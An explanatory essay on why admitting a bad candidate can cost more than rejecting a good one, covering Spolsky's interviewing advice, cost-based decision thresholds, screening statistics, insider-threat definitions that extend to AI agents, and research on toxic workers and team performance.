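# Why a bad hire can cost more than a rejected good candidate: unequal errors in granting access

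## Admitting or rejecting a candidate: the decision and its two errors

An access-granting decision is a choice to admit or reject a candidate for a role with the power to affect things of value. Employers make such decisions when they hire, banks when they lend, and security agencies when they clear staff to see secrets. The candidate may also be an AI system that an organisation might connect to its files and accounts. The decision-maker can err by admitting a candidate who does harm or by rejecting one who would have done good. Common practical advice is that the first error is much worse.

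Joel Spolsky, a programmer who co-founded Fog Creek Software and Stack Overflow, gave a well-known version of this argument in *The Guerrilla Guide to Interviewing (version 3.0)*, an October 2006 essay on his blog, Joel on Software. He told interviewers that rejecting a good candidate is "much, much better" than accepting a bad one. He argues that a bad programmer writes faulty code, which colleagues must spend time fixing, and demoralises the good employees. Firing the person can take months, especially if they go to court, and is sometimes impossible. Managers also hesitate to do it, he says, because the person is likeable or badly needs the job. He thinks a good candidate loses little by being rejected, since anyone that smart will get plenty of other offers. He tells interviewers who worry about running out of people to hire to pretend that 900 more are waiting outside.

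Spolsky therefore concludes that an interviewer who is unsure whether a candidate is good must say no. Doubts from two of six interviewers are enough to block a hire. He thinks doubtful cases are common. A few quick questions identify the people who lack basic skills, and a few candidates are plainly brilliant, but a large number in between are "maybes", and he wants to hire none of them.

Spolsky (2000), in *The Guerrilla Guide to Interviewing*, gave the same advice but justified it only by the money and effort that a bad hire wastes and the bugs that then need fixing. The 2006 text added the difficulty of firing, the damage to morale and the good candidate's other offers.

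Many people in the software industry agreed with Spolsky. Jeff Atwood, who founded Stack Overflow with him, writes in Coding Horror's *We Hire the Best, Just Like Everyone Else* that he could have cited two dozen articles with the same message, though its strictness always made him uncomfortable. Rachel Thomas, in *How to Make Tech Interviews a Little Less Awful* (2017), quotes PayPal cofounder Max Levchin, who was sure that the young company had turned away many good people but hired very few bad ones. The same reasoning applies in lending, where a default costs the bank more than a repaid loan earns, as *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) notes. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) adds that a company may not worry about missing good applicants if it expects many reasonably qualified ones, a condition that Spolsky only asks his readers to imagine.

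### The four outcomes

A candidate is either good or bad for the role, and the organisation either admits or rejects them.

| | Organisation admits | Organisation rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good candidate** | Correct admission: the organisation gets the benefit | Wrongful rejection: the organisation forgoes the benefit |
| **Bad candidate** | Bad admission: the organisation suffers the harm | Correct rejection: the organisation avoids the harm |

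"Good" and "bad" here describe what the candidate would do in the role, on balance, not their character. Neither error implies carelessness, because even someone who weighs the evidence perfectly will make both errors when the evidence is imperfect.

The division into two kinds of candidate is too coarse for those Spolsky calls maybes. A middling programmer who contributes slightly more than they cost does no net harm, so hiring them is not a bad admission in the table's sense. Spolsky would still reject them, because he thinks the company is better off waiting for a stronger candidate. The value of any admission therefore depends on the alternative, which is usually to reject the candidate and keep looking.

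A screen is any test that comes before admission, such as an interview or a background check. With a given screen, reducing one of the two errors increases the other, and only a better screen can reduce both. In *The Importance of Selection*, a chapter from a Canadian textbook on personnel management published by eCampusOntario, Stéphane Brutus and Nora Baronian give the example of the American space agency, whose extremely rigorous selection of astronauts keeps out most unsuitable people but must also keep out many strong ones. Quality engineers face the same trade-off when they decide whether a manufacturing process is reliable enough to approve. In *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), a heavier penalty on approving bad processes lets fewer of them through but causes more good ones to be rejected. These mistaken rejections rise most steeply for processes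 close to the threshold.

The two errors also differ in how easily people can see them. Everyone in the office can notice a bad hire, but a rejected good candidate goes elsewhere, and the company seldom learns what it missed. Brutus and Baronian had to turn to professional sport for a clear case. In the 1984 National Hockey League draft, teams passed over Patrick Roy for two rounds before one took him, and he became one of the greatest goaltenders in the game's history. If every team had rejected him, nobody could have known it was a mistake.

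### Why the usual names for the errors mislead

Both errors have technical names, but different fields use the names in opposite ways. A "positive" is a case of what the assessor is looking for, which differs between fields. An employer is looking for good workers, so Brutus and Baronian use "false positive" for a hire who turns out to perform poorly. An examiner who gives lie-detector tests for a security agency is looking for spies, so the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of such tests for the US government, uses "false positive" for a loyal employee who fails the test.

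The term "false alarm" is also ambiguous. The National Research Council uses it for loyal employees who fail screening, while *Usefulness of Selection Devices*, a Texas Wesleyan University textbook chapter on hiring, uses it for people a company hired and then had to replace.

The statistical terms "Type I error" and "Type II error" have the same problem. A Type I error means rejecting a true starting hypothesis, so the label depends on which hypothesis one starts with. Someone who starts by supposing that the candidate is unsuitable makes a Type I error by hiring a bad one, and Brutus and Baronian use the term this way. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, a study of how organisations approve projects, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) use the terms the other way round, so that a Type I error is rejecting a good project and a Type II error is approving a bad one. A manager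 who was advised to avoid Type I errors in Brutus and Baronian's sense, but applied Sah and Stiglitz's definition, would loosen the screen instead of tightening it.

Quality engineers have clearer terms. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* calls the two errors a "false accept" and a "false reject", which are hard to confuse. "Bad admission" and "wrongful rejection" also name the decision that turned out to be mistaken. "Wrongful" has no legal meaning here, so a candidate can be wrongfully rejected without having had any right to the place.

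### Access and insiders

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, an essay that applies ideas from personnel security to AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) explain that an organisation trusts someone by giving them access to things it values, such as data, people, infrastructure, intellectual property and reputation. A successful candidate gains this kind of access, which includes much more than passwords and door passes. For example, a new salesperson who can make promises to customers has access to the firm's reputation from the first day.

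Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays this trust by exploiting legitimate access in ways that could cause harm, or by intending to. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) used to define an insider similarly, as someone who exploits their legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or intends to. In May 2023 it adopted a much broader definition, which covers everyone an organisation has ever allowed to use its resources or know about them. NPSA's research had indicated that people with legitimate access also cause harm unintentionally. The old wording also gave no separate names to the many people who have access and the few who become a threat. NPSA now uses "insider threat" only for insiders who intend to cause harm or are likely to, and "insider event" for activity that does or could cause harm, whether or not anyone intended it.

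American guidance also starts from access. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, distinguishes insiders who mean harm from negligent ones, who know the security rules but ignore them, and from those who have accidents, such as mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. British guidance still takes this broad view. WaterISAC's *UK National Protective Security Authority* (2026), a summary of newer NPSA guidance, describes a "spectrum of intent" from unintentional to intentional.

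The bad hires in Spolsky's essay betray nobody, so whether they count as insiders depends on the definition. One example is a programmer who reads about a design technique, misunderstands it, and rebuilds the company's core code around it until nothing works. This programmer is not an insider if insiders must betray trust, but is one under NPSA's definition, which makes the broken code the result of an insider event. Martin and Mercer are more willing to include such people than their definition suggests. They count competence as one of four dimensions of trustworthiness, along with benign intentions, integrity and consistency. They also accept that some insiders do harm unwittingly, which fits a little awkwardly with the word "betrays" in their definition.

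Martin and Mercer point out that their definition of an insider covers AI systems once "entity" replaces "person". The British and American definitions are broad about intentions but cover only persons. *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (SecureWorld, 2026) reports that CISA's 2026 revision of its guide to insider threats dealt with AI that someone uses to manipulate employees, but left out AI systems as a source of insider risk in their own right. In the same article, Rex Booth, the chief information security officer of the software company SailPoint, argues that the category now includes AI agents (AI systems that take actions by themselves) when they operate inside a business. Booth's view is more useful for decisions about granting access, because an agent with valid credentials can delete a database or send out a confidential file just as an employee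 can, and the organisation has to decide beforehand whether to let it in. The argument here needs the broad part of each definition, so an insider is anyone, human or AI, with authorised access, whatever their intentions.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms, Spolsky's case extends from hiring programmers to granting access of any kind. It rests on four premises:

1. A bad insider can cost more than a good one brings.
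2. The damage is hard to undo.
3. Rejecting a good candidate is cheap, and the organisation can correct the mistake.
4. The screen can tell good candidates from bad ones well enough.

If all four claims hold, an organisation is right to reject candidates it seriously doubts. But each is an empirical claim that may be true of one role and false of another, and writers on hiring disagree about which error usually costs more. *The Importance of Selection Decisions* (2024), Melanie Hapke's eCampusOntario textbook chapter, adapts Brutus and Baronian's text but adds that missing a good candidate "may be even more costly" than hiring a bad one, since the good candidate may join a competitor or start a business.

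The argument depends mostly on the claim that a bad insider does more harm than a good one does good. Let L be the net loss from admitting a bad candidate and G the net benefit of admitting a good one, both measured against rejecting the candidate and continuing to search. The bar, meaning the lowest probability of being good at which the organisation should admit someone, is then L/(L+G). Spolsky's essay describes bugs and demoralised colleagues, which are evidence about L, but he puts no figure on either quantity. He also writes that a few of the best programmers could finish in a week what many others could not begin in six months, which suggests that G can be large as well.

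Whether a hiring mistake can be reversed is a separate question from how much damage it does. If a company can end a contract the next morning and restore its files from a backup, it can reasonably try people it is unsure about, even though each failure is a nuisance. The months it takes to dismiss someone matter to Spolsky's case because losses build up in the meantime. Removing an insider also doesn't repair the damage already done, since a spy who loses access still knows the secrets they have learned.

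The premise that rejecting a good candidate does little harm combines claims about two parties. The claim that good candidates will find other offers is about the candidate's loss, while the claim that 900 more people are waiting is about the employer's. The second claim may be false even when the rejected candidate does very well elsewhere. Spolsky doesn't assert it; he only asks interviewers to pretend it is true. In the 2000 version, he was more open about who bears the loss, telling interviewers that a shortage of hires was a problem for the recruiter, the personnel department and himself, so the loss still fell on the company.

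The advice to reject every doubtful candidate assumes that interviewers' doubts have something to do with how candidates would turn out, which is the easiest of its premises to overlook. If the doubts were no better than coin tosses, a stricter rule would let in fewer people, but the share of bad ones among them would stay the same.

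## How the costs of the two errors set the bar

Interviewers are never completely sure about a candidate, so Spolsky's advice to reject anyone they doubt is usable only if it states how much doubt is too much. L and G determine that amount.

### From the costs to the bar

Let q be the probability that a candidate is good, given everything the organisation knows. Admitting the candidate brings a gain of G with probability q and a loss of L with probability 1 − q. Rejecting the candidate counts as zero, because G and L already express the difference from rejecting and continuing to search. On average, admission therefore pays when

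qG > (1 − q)L.

Moving the terms in q to one side gives q(L + G) > L, and dividing by L + G gives q > L/(L + G), so the bar is L/(L + G).

If L equals G, the bar is 0.50 and the organisation should admit anyone who is more likely to be good than bad. If L is 9G, the bar is 0.90, and if L is 99G, it is 0.99. At the 0.90 bar, ten candidates who each have a 90% chance of being good will include, on average, nine good ones and one bad one, so the nine gains of G cancel the one loss of 9G.

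Only the ratio of L to G matters, so an organisation needs to estimate how many good admissions would make up for one bad one, but doesn't need to put a money value on either error. The same ratio makes Spolsky's advice testable. An interviewer who is 80% sure that a candidate is good should say no only if the loss from a bad hire is more than four times the gain from a good one. Anything that makes mistakes easier to undo, such as quick dismissal, lowers L and therefore lowers the bar.

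The rule assumes that gains and losses average out over many decisions. If a single embezzler could bankrupt a small firm, the firm may not last long enough to benefit from the nine good hires. Its L therefore has to include the loss of the whole business, which can push the bar very high.

### The pool of other applicants

G is the gain from admitting a good candidate rather than rejecting them, so it depends on what the firm would do after a rejection. Suppose that a good hire is worth $100,000 more to a firm than an empty post, and that a bad hire leaves it $100,000 worse off than an empty post. If nobody else is likely to apply, rejecting the candidate means leaving the post empty, so G and L are both $100,000 and the bar is 0.50. Now suppose that many strong applicants are waiting, and that continuing the search is worth $60,000 on average, after subtracting interview costs and allowing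 for the chance that the next hire is bad. Admitting a good candidate now gains only $40,000 over continuing the search, while admitting a bad one loses $160,000 because the firm also gives up the value of the search. The bar for the same candidate therefore rises to 0.80.

A deep pool therefore raises the bar by lowering G and raising L, and a shrinking pool lowers it. Spolsky's argument depends heavily on his 900 imaginary applicants. His interviewers are right to be choosy if those applicants exist, but if they don't, an interviewer who acts as if they do will apply a bar of 0.80 when the correct one is 0.50. Rejecting a candidate with a 70% chance of being good then costs the firm $40,000 on average.

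In the blog post *The Ethics of False Negatives in Interviewing*, drmaciver correctly compares the cost of a bad hire with the cost of continuing to search, and argues that the bad hire almost always costs much more. The post adds that this holds only if there are many candidates, a tolerable share of them are good, and the interviews don't reject too many of the good ones.

Both costs must also be measured from the same baseline. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows how easy this is to get wrong, using the cost table that accompanied a well-known German dataset on bank loans. The table assigned a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to both correct decisions. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both refusals must have the same cost. The missed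 profit of 1 should be counted as a benefit of the repaid loan.

In that example, the slip distorts the bank's total costs but leaves the bar at 5/6, because moving the profit doesn't change the difference between lending and refusing. Mixing baselines can also change the bar. If the firm above compares a good hire with the next applicant (G = $40,000) but a bad hire with an empty post (L = $100,000), it gets a bar of 0.71 instead of 0.80.

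### Adding the screen

So far we have taken q as given. In practice an organisation starts with a base rate, the share π of good candidates in the pool, and then learns more from a screen. How informative a screen's result is depends on how much more common it is among good candidates than among bad ones, which the likelihood ratio measures. If 30% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones get a certain score, the likelihood ratio of that score is 3.

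Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that a candidate is good after the screen, q/(1 − q), equal the odds before it, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The bar also has an odds form, since q exceeds L/(L+G) exactly when q/(1 − q) exceeds L/G. Combining the two, the organisation should admit a candidate when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − π)/π) × (L/G).

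Komiyama and Shimao (2018), in *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome*, derive the same cut-off for a firm that earns a fixed amount from each qualified hire and loses a fixed amount on each unqualified one.

The first factor can matter as much as the second. If only one applicant in five is good, the first factor equals 4, so even an organisation that minds both errors equally needs evidence of four to one in a candidate's favour. When bad candidates are rare, the formula is surprisingly lenient. If L is 99G and 99% of applicants are good, the two factors cancel, and the organisation should admit anyone whose result is even slightly more typical of a good candidate than of a bad one. The bar is then a 0.99 probability of being good, which the average applicant in this pool meets before the screen begins.

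How many good candidates a high bar rejects depends on how well the screen separates them from bad ones. Suppose that half the applicants are good and that the screen gives each applicant a score. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1, and they average 0 for bad candidates and 1 for good ones, so the two curves overlap a great deal. The likelihood ratio of a score s is then e^(s − 1/2). If L equals G, the ratio must exceed 1, so the bar is a score of 0.5. With that bar, the screen rejects 31% of the good candidates and admits 31% of the bad ones.

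If L is 10G, the ratio has to exceed 10, and the cut-off rises to 2.80. Only 0.25% of the bad candidates score that high, but the screen also rejects about 96% of the good ones, whose average score is 1.

With a better screen, on which good candidates average 3, the cut-off for L = 10G is 2.27. This is below the typical good candidate's score, and the organisation rejects only about 23% of good candidates. For 1,000 applicants, half of them good, the numbers are as follows.

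| Average score of good candidates | Ratio of L to G | Cut-off score | Good candidates admitted (of 500) | Bad candidates admitted (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 346 | 154 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.80 | 18 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.50 | 467 | 33 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.27 | 384 | 6 |

The strict cut-off is still correct for the weak screen. If L is 10G and the organisation keeps the cut-off at 0.50, it gains 346G from the good hires and loses over 1,500G on the bad ones. With the strict cut-off, it gains about 18G and loses about 13G. The net gain from examining 1,000 people is about 5G, little more than the organisation would get by rejecting everyone. If each interview costs more than about half a percent of G, it would do better not to recruit. The better screen yields about 326G from the same applicants at the same costs.

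So an organisation that fears bad admissions has more to gain from a better screen than from a higher cut-off on a poor one. One way to improve a screen is to repeat it. If nine interviews were each as informative as the weak screen, and their errors were independent, their average score would separate good candidates from bad as well as the better screen does. Nine real interviews would achieve less, because interviewers who see the same CV and share the same prejudices won't make independent errors.

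Besides admitting or rejecting a candidate, an employer can also test again. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019) studies an employer who draws candidates from an endless pool and gives them fallible tests. In one case each test errs a third of the time, and an employer with a limited budget for tests gets the smallest share of unskilled hires by requiring three passes out of three. If half of the pool is skilled, someone who has passed two of three has a 67% chance of being skilled, against 50% for an untested candidate, so it is wasteful to discard the first and start again with the second. Cohen and colleagues show that the employer does better by testing each candidate until the evidence either clears the bar or makes the candidate look worse than a new one. On this analysis, many of the "maybes" Spolsky would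 turn away should get another interview.

A screen can also work better for some candidates than for others. drmaciver thinks interviewers find it easier to judge people who share their culture, because conversation flows and they know what to look for. Suppose the better screen in the table describes how well an interviewer judges candidates who share their culture, and the weak one how well they judge candidates who don't. With L at 10G, the same bar rejects 23% of the good candidates in the first group and 96% in the second, even if the interviewer bears no ill will towards anyone.

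### When strictness makes hires worse

Some ways of being stricter raise the share of bad people among those admitted, although in the examples above a stricter rule always lowers that share. Take 1,000 applicants of whom 20% are good, and a screen that passes 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The organisation hires 160 good people and 80 bad ones, so a third of its hires are bad. To reduce that share, it lets every interviewer veto a candidate for any reason. Suppose the vetoes are arbitrary and fall more heavily on good candidates, so that the pass rates drop to 40% and 8%. The organisation now hires 80 good people and 64 bad ones, and 44% of its hires are bad.

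The vetoes reduced the number of bad hires from 80 to 64. But an organisation that still has 240 posts to fill will interview more people. It now needs about 1,667 applicants, and about 107 of the 240 it hires will be bad.

An organisation that leaves the posts empty cannot justify the vetoes either. Per 1,000 applicants, the original screen is worth 160G − 80L and the screen with vetoes is worth 80G − 64L. The vetoes are an improvement only if L is more than 5G, but then both screens lose money and the organisation would do better to reject everyone.

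Random vetoes would leave the share of bad hires at a third. The share gets worse only if interviewers veto people for something that is more common among the good candidates who reach that stage. An interviewer might reject people who argue with them, when the best engineers are the ones most willing to argue. The bad candidates who get that far may also be unusually good at avoiding offence. An organisation that counts only its rejections could mistake such vetoes for high standards.

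Raising the cut-off on a single informative score increases the share of good people among those accepted, provided that a higher score always means a higher likelihood ratio. Statisticians call this condition the monotone likelihood ratio property, and Komiyama and Shimao assume it in their model. The share rises because each person between the old cut-off and the new one is less likely to be good than anyone who remains. Cohen and colleagues find that, for a fixed number of tests, a higher threshold lowers the share of unskilled people among the hired and raises the share of skilled people among the rejected.

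A higher score does not always make a candidate more likely to be good. Suppose that good candidates' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while bad candidates' scores average 0 but spread twice as widely, perhaps because the group includes both very weak candidates and a few practised deceivers. The likelihood ratio of good to bad then rises only until a score of about 1.3 and falls afterwards. With equal numbers of good and bad applicants, 38% of hires are bad if the cut-off is 1, and 75% are bad if it is 3. The right policy in such a case is to treat extremely high scores as a warning, though few organisations would think to do so.

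Strictness can also backfire more slowly, because applicants respond to the rule. In Komiyama and Shimao's model, people decide whether to make the effort to become qualified. Their gain from doing so is proportional to the difference between a qualified and an unqualified applicant's chance of acceptance. On the weak screen with L equal to G, these chances are 69% and 31%, a difference of 38 percentage points. When L rises to 10G, they fall to 3.6% and 0.25%, a difference of about 3 points. Hardly anyone would then find the effort worthwhile, so the share of good applicants would fall and the formula would give an even higher cut-off.

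Komiyama and Shimao, building on work by the economists Coate and Loury, show that the same pool of applicants can settle into more than one stable state. In one, the firm expects few qualified applicants and sets a high threshold, and few people bother to qualify. In another, the firm expects more and sets a lower threshold, and more people qualify. The second state is better for the firm and the applicants taken together, but a firm in the first might never find out, because its experience confirms its low opinion of the pool.

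### Where the rule comes from

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, the statisticians Neyman and Pearson (1933) built their theory around the trade-off between two kinds of error. They recalled Laplace's question of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. They wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. Mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

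Their method therefore leaves out L and G. As Wald (1942) explains in *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, it holds the probability of one error constant and makes the other as small as possible. An employer could use it by admitting at most 1% of bad candidates and as many good ones as that limit allows. On the weak screen above, the cut-off would be 2.33 and about 9% of the good candidates would pass. The likelihood ratio at that score is 6.2, so with half the applicants good, the employer has in effect decided that L is 6.2 times G. Any such limit implies a ratio between L and G, even if the employer never considered one.

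Abraham Wald added the harm done by each error to the theory. According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, a biography from the University of St Andrews, his 1939 paper treated testing and estimation as special cases of one general decision problem. It defined loss functions, which measure how bad each mistake is, and decision rules that combine those losses with prior probabilities. The likelihood-ratio cut-off for admission is a simple rule of this type. In the Second World War, engineers worked on the same trade-off for radar operators, who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft. Their approach became known as signal detection theory. CREATE (2022), a security research centre at the University of Southern California, proposes using it to decide which air passengers to treat as dangerous.

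Medicine has the same bar for deciding when to treat a patient. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer with introducing the idea to clinical decisions in 1975, when they asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the answer. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the net harm of treating one who doesn't. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), which equals H/(H + B). Treatment corresponds to admission and the patient who has the disease to the good candidate, so B is G and H is L. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills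 quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of ordering a test. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. The same reasoning shows when a screen is worth using. Suppose the screen that passes 80% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones costs nothing, and L is 9G. A candidate whose chance of being good is below 53% before screening stays under the bar of 0.90 even after a pass, and one whose chance is above about 98% stays over it even after a fail. In either case the result cannot change the decision, and any cost of testing narrows the useful range further.

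Clinicians have not used the model widely. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds usually looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. One of their explanations is double counting, in which the same outcome enters both the probability and the costs. Employers could make the same mistake. Suppose one in ten dishonest clerks ever steals. If 1 − q is the chance that a clerk will steal, L should be the full cost of a theft. A manager who uses a tenth of that cost, because most dishonest clerks never steal, counts the one-in-ten chance twice and sets the bar too low.

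Elkan brought the rule into machine learning, where programs that sort cases into two classes usually choose the more probable class, which amounts to a bar of 0.50. Elkan argued that the program should instead estimate the probability and apply a threshold calculated from the costs. It can then be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. In Elkan's example, the bank earns 2% on a legitimate payment and loses the whole amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate customer costs it $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudster is worth $20. The bar therefore depends on the size of the payment, and is 0.85 for $100 and 0.96 for $1,000. A customer with a 90% chance of being genuine should be able to make the smaller payment but not the larger one.

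## How much harm a bad admission can do, with or without malice

Rejecting every doubtful candidate makes sense only if L is many times G. We can expect this in many jobs because people's time and skill limit what they can contribute, while the harm they can do depends on the value of what they can access. A payments clerk who never makes a mistake saves the firm some trouble each week, but a single mistyped account number can send a year's profit to a stranger.

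Harm also grows the longer a mistake goes unnoticed. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, gives the example of Rembrandt's workshop. One assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the figure was acceptable. A bad canvas did little harm if someone threw it out at once, but a fault that nobody saw until the end wasted the work of all three. In Kremer's model of work done in stages like this, the most skilled workers take the last stages, because mistakes there destroy the most.

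### When one weak member spoils the whole product

Kremer's main model covers work in which every task has to go right. Its name comes from the O-rings of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because this one component, among thousands, malfunctioned in the cold. Leaving out capital and a scale factor, output in the model is

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where n is the number of tasks and each q is a worker's reliability, meaning the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A worker with a q of 0.95 might do the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product otherwise, or might always leave a small flaw that takes 5% off the price. Kremer assumes that workers make their mistakes independently and that two mediocre workers cannot stand in for one good one.

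Suppose a team of five all have a reliability of 0.95, and the organisation replaces one of them.

| Reliability of the fifth member | Output if every task must succeed | Output if the five contributions simply add up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

If every task must succeed, a weak replacement lowers the team's result by 0.37, while an excellent one raises it by only 0.03. Because the loss is about 11 times the gain, the team should accept a replacement only if the probability that they are excellent rather than weak is at least 0.92.

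The loss is much larger than the gain because someone at 0.95 is already near the maximum, so a replacement has much more room to be worse than to be better. Multiplication doesn't cause this imbalance, since the ratio of loss to gain, before rounding, is the same in the last column. But it does make the effect on output larger, with the weak member reducing the first team's output by 47% and the second team's by about 9%.

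The usual standard of recruits therefore matters a great deal. If all five members were at 0.60, and the next applicant probably would be too, hiring someone at 0.50 would lower reliability in the fifth post by 0.10, while hiring someone at 0.99 would raise it by 0.39. G would then be about four times L, and the bar would fall to 0.20. The model also doesn't support leaving a post empty, as Spolsky would, because even a worker at 0.50 is better than a vacancy when the product is worthless if nobody does one of the tasks.

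Some work needs only one person to succeed. Kremer mentions a backup pilot. If each pilot succeeds 95% of the time, at least one succeeds 99.75% of the time, and replacing one with a pilot who succeeds 50% of the time lowers this only to 97.5%. If the flight needed both to succeed, the same replacement would lower the chance from 90% to 47.5%.

The asymmetry reverses when only the best result counts. Suppose five chemists search separately for a new drug, each would find a compound worth $10 million, and the company will develop only the best one. If the company replaces one of the chemists with someone who finds nothing, it still has a $10 million compound. If the replacement finds a compound worth $100 million, the company gains $90 million. L is then little more than a wasted salary, so the company should take chances on unusual applicants, provided it can recognise the best compound and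 a poor chemist doesn't disrupt the others.

Both kinds of work can exist side by side, as they do in *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a model of why some countries are so much richer than others. In the model, problems at any point in a production chain can cut output substantially. But consumers can easily substitute one final product for another, so national income depends disproportionately on the most productive producers. The drug company could likewise take chances when hiring chemists to look for compounds and be strict when hiring technicians to check the doses.

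### What harmful employees cost

In *Toxic Workers* (2015), Housman and Minor estimated both L and G in dollars. They used records from a company that sells job tests to employers, covering 58,542 hourly workers at 11 firms. The workers had frontline service jobs, many of them in firms that handle customer care or sales for other businesses. Housman and Minor counted a worker as "toxic" if the firm fired them for an egregious violation of its rules, such as fraud, falsifying documents, sexual harassment or violence. About 4.5% of the workers met this definition.

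The study supports the idea that bad conduct spreads. When the share of toxic colleagues on a worker's team rose by one standard deviation, the worker's risk of being dismissed for such conduct at any given time rose by 46%. Firms placed new hires wherever they needed people, which was close to random, so it is unlikely that troublemakers chose to work together. But the same pattern would appear if a firm dismissed three colleagues for the same fraud, so the figure may overstate how much people learn bad conduct from each other.

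Housman and Minor estimate that avoiding a toxic worker saves $12,489, while hiring someone in the top 1% for output saves $5,303. Both figures use an average worker as the baseline, so they can be used directly in the formula for the bar. Their figures for less exceptional performers give higher bars.

| Output rank of the good hire | Gain over an average worker | Bar, with L at $12,489 |
|---|---|---|
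| Top 1% | $5,303 | 0.70 |
| Top 5% | $3,875 | 0.76 |
| Top 10% | $3,251 | 0.79 |
| Top 25% | $1,951 | 0.86 |

The two figures measure different things. The $12,489 is only the cost of replacing other employees who leave because of the toxic worker. Housman and Minor call it a likely lower bound because it leaves out lawsuits, fines, low morale and the time replacements need to learn the job. In the Harvard Gazette's *Beware of those toxic co-workers*, Minor also said that surveys of client companies' customers, which were not part of the study, suggested damage to the firms' reputation for service. The figure also omits the toxic workers' own output, which could offset some of the cost, since they worked faster than average, though probably less well. The $5,303 is a star performer's extra output valued at average wages, and it is an upper bound because stars often cost more to employ.

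Even if the true cost of a toxic worker were twice as high, the bar against a top performer would be only 0.82. That justifies some care, but not rejecting every doubtful applicant. Most applicants for these jobs are neither toxic nor top performers. If 4.5% of workers are toxic, the expected turnover cost they cause is about $560 per hire. A test that detected every toxic applicant would be worth roughly that much per hire, which might pay for a longer interview but not for a search lasting months.

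Housman and Minor also looked for warning signs. Workers whom the job test classed as self-regarding had a 22% higher risk of dismissal for misconduct, and the risk was similarly elevated for those who claimed that rules are always there to be followed. Workers who overrated their own computer skills were also at higher risk, but they were more productive. Housman and Minor calculate that one standard deviation more of this overconfidence saves $122 in wages but adds $1,327 in expected turnover costs, and conclude that firms should avoid it.

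That calculation seems to contain an error. The $1,327 is about 11% of $12,489, but the 11% is a relative increase on a base of 4.5%, so the risk rises by only about half a percentage point. The expected cost is then about $60, less than the $122 gained. On these numbers, the firms were right to hire confident people unless a toxic worker costs more than about $25,000.

### How one person affects a group

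*How, When, and Why Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Felps, Mitchell and Byington, 2006) proposes how one member can harm a team. It reviews earlier research on members who persistently withhold effort, express negative moods or break norms of respect, for example by insulting people. In this account, teammates first try to change the person's behaviour or remove them. If that fails, perhaps because the person has seniority or rare expertise, the others feel unfairly treated and lose trust. They defend themselves by withdrawing or lashing out, which reduces cooperation.

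The best evidence in the review comes from studies of personality. Across 51 manufacturing teams, a team's lowest individual scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness correlated with its performance at 0.34 and 0.32. The lowest scores also predicted communication and conflict better than the team's average or highest scores did. In another study, groups of socially calm people produced an average of 85.5 ideas, and groups of anxious people 45.8. Groups with two calm and two anxious members averaged 53.2, well below the midpoint of about 66 between the other two averages.

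Felps and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. Most of the findings were incidental to what the researchers had set out to study, and personality scores are a poor substitute for what people do at work. The correlations are also modest, since a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in performance. The University of Washington's press release about the review, *Rotten to the core* (2007), states more boldly that a single bad member can ruin a group and that one or two good members cannot repair it.

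In a later experiment, described in This American Life's *Ruining It for the Rest of Us*, Felps gave small groups a task and planted an actor in some of them. The actor behaved like a jerk, a slacker or a depressive, and within 45 minutes the other members started to behave the same way. GovLoop's *Are You The Bad Apple?* quotes the broadcast as reporting that these groups performed 30 to 40 percent worse than the others, and Coding Horror's *The Bad Apple* repeats the figure.

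That is a large effect, but the figure comes from accounts of a radio programme, and an actor who stays in character is harder to win over than most colleagues. The groups also had less than an hour together, whereas a real team has weeks to complain to a manager. The comparison is relevant only to L, so comparing L with G would also require groups with an unusually helpful actor.

### Rare, very large losses

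Hourly service workers can seldom ruin their employer, but people in some other jobs can. A 0.1% chance of a $100 million loss has an expected cost of $100,000, nearly 180 times the $560 per hire in Housman and Minor's firms. Actual losses can be even larger. Housman and Minor mention the "London Whale" affair, in which trading misconduct cost JPMorgan billions.

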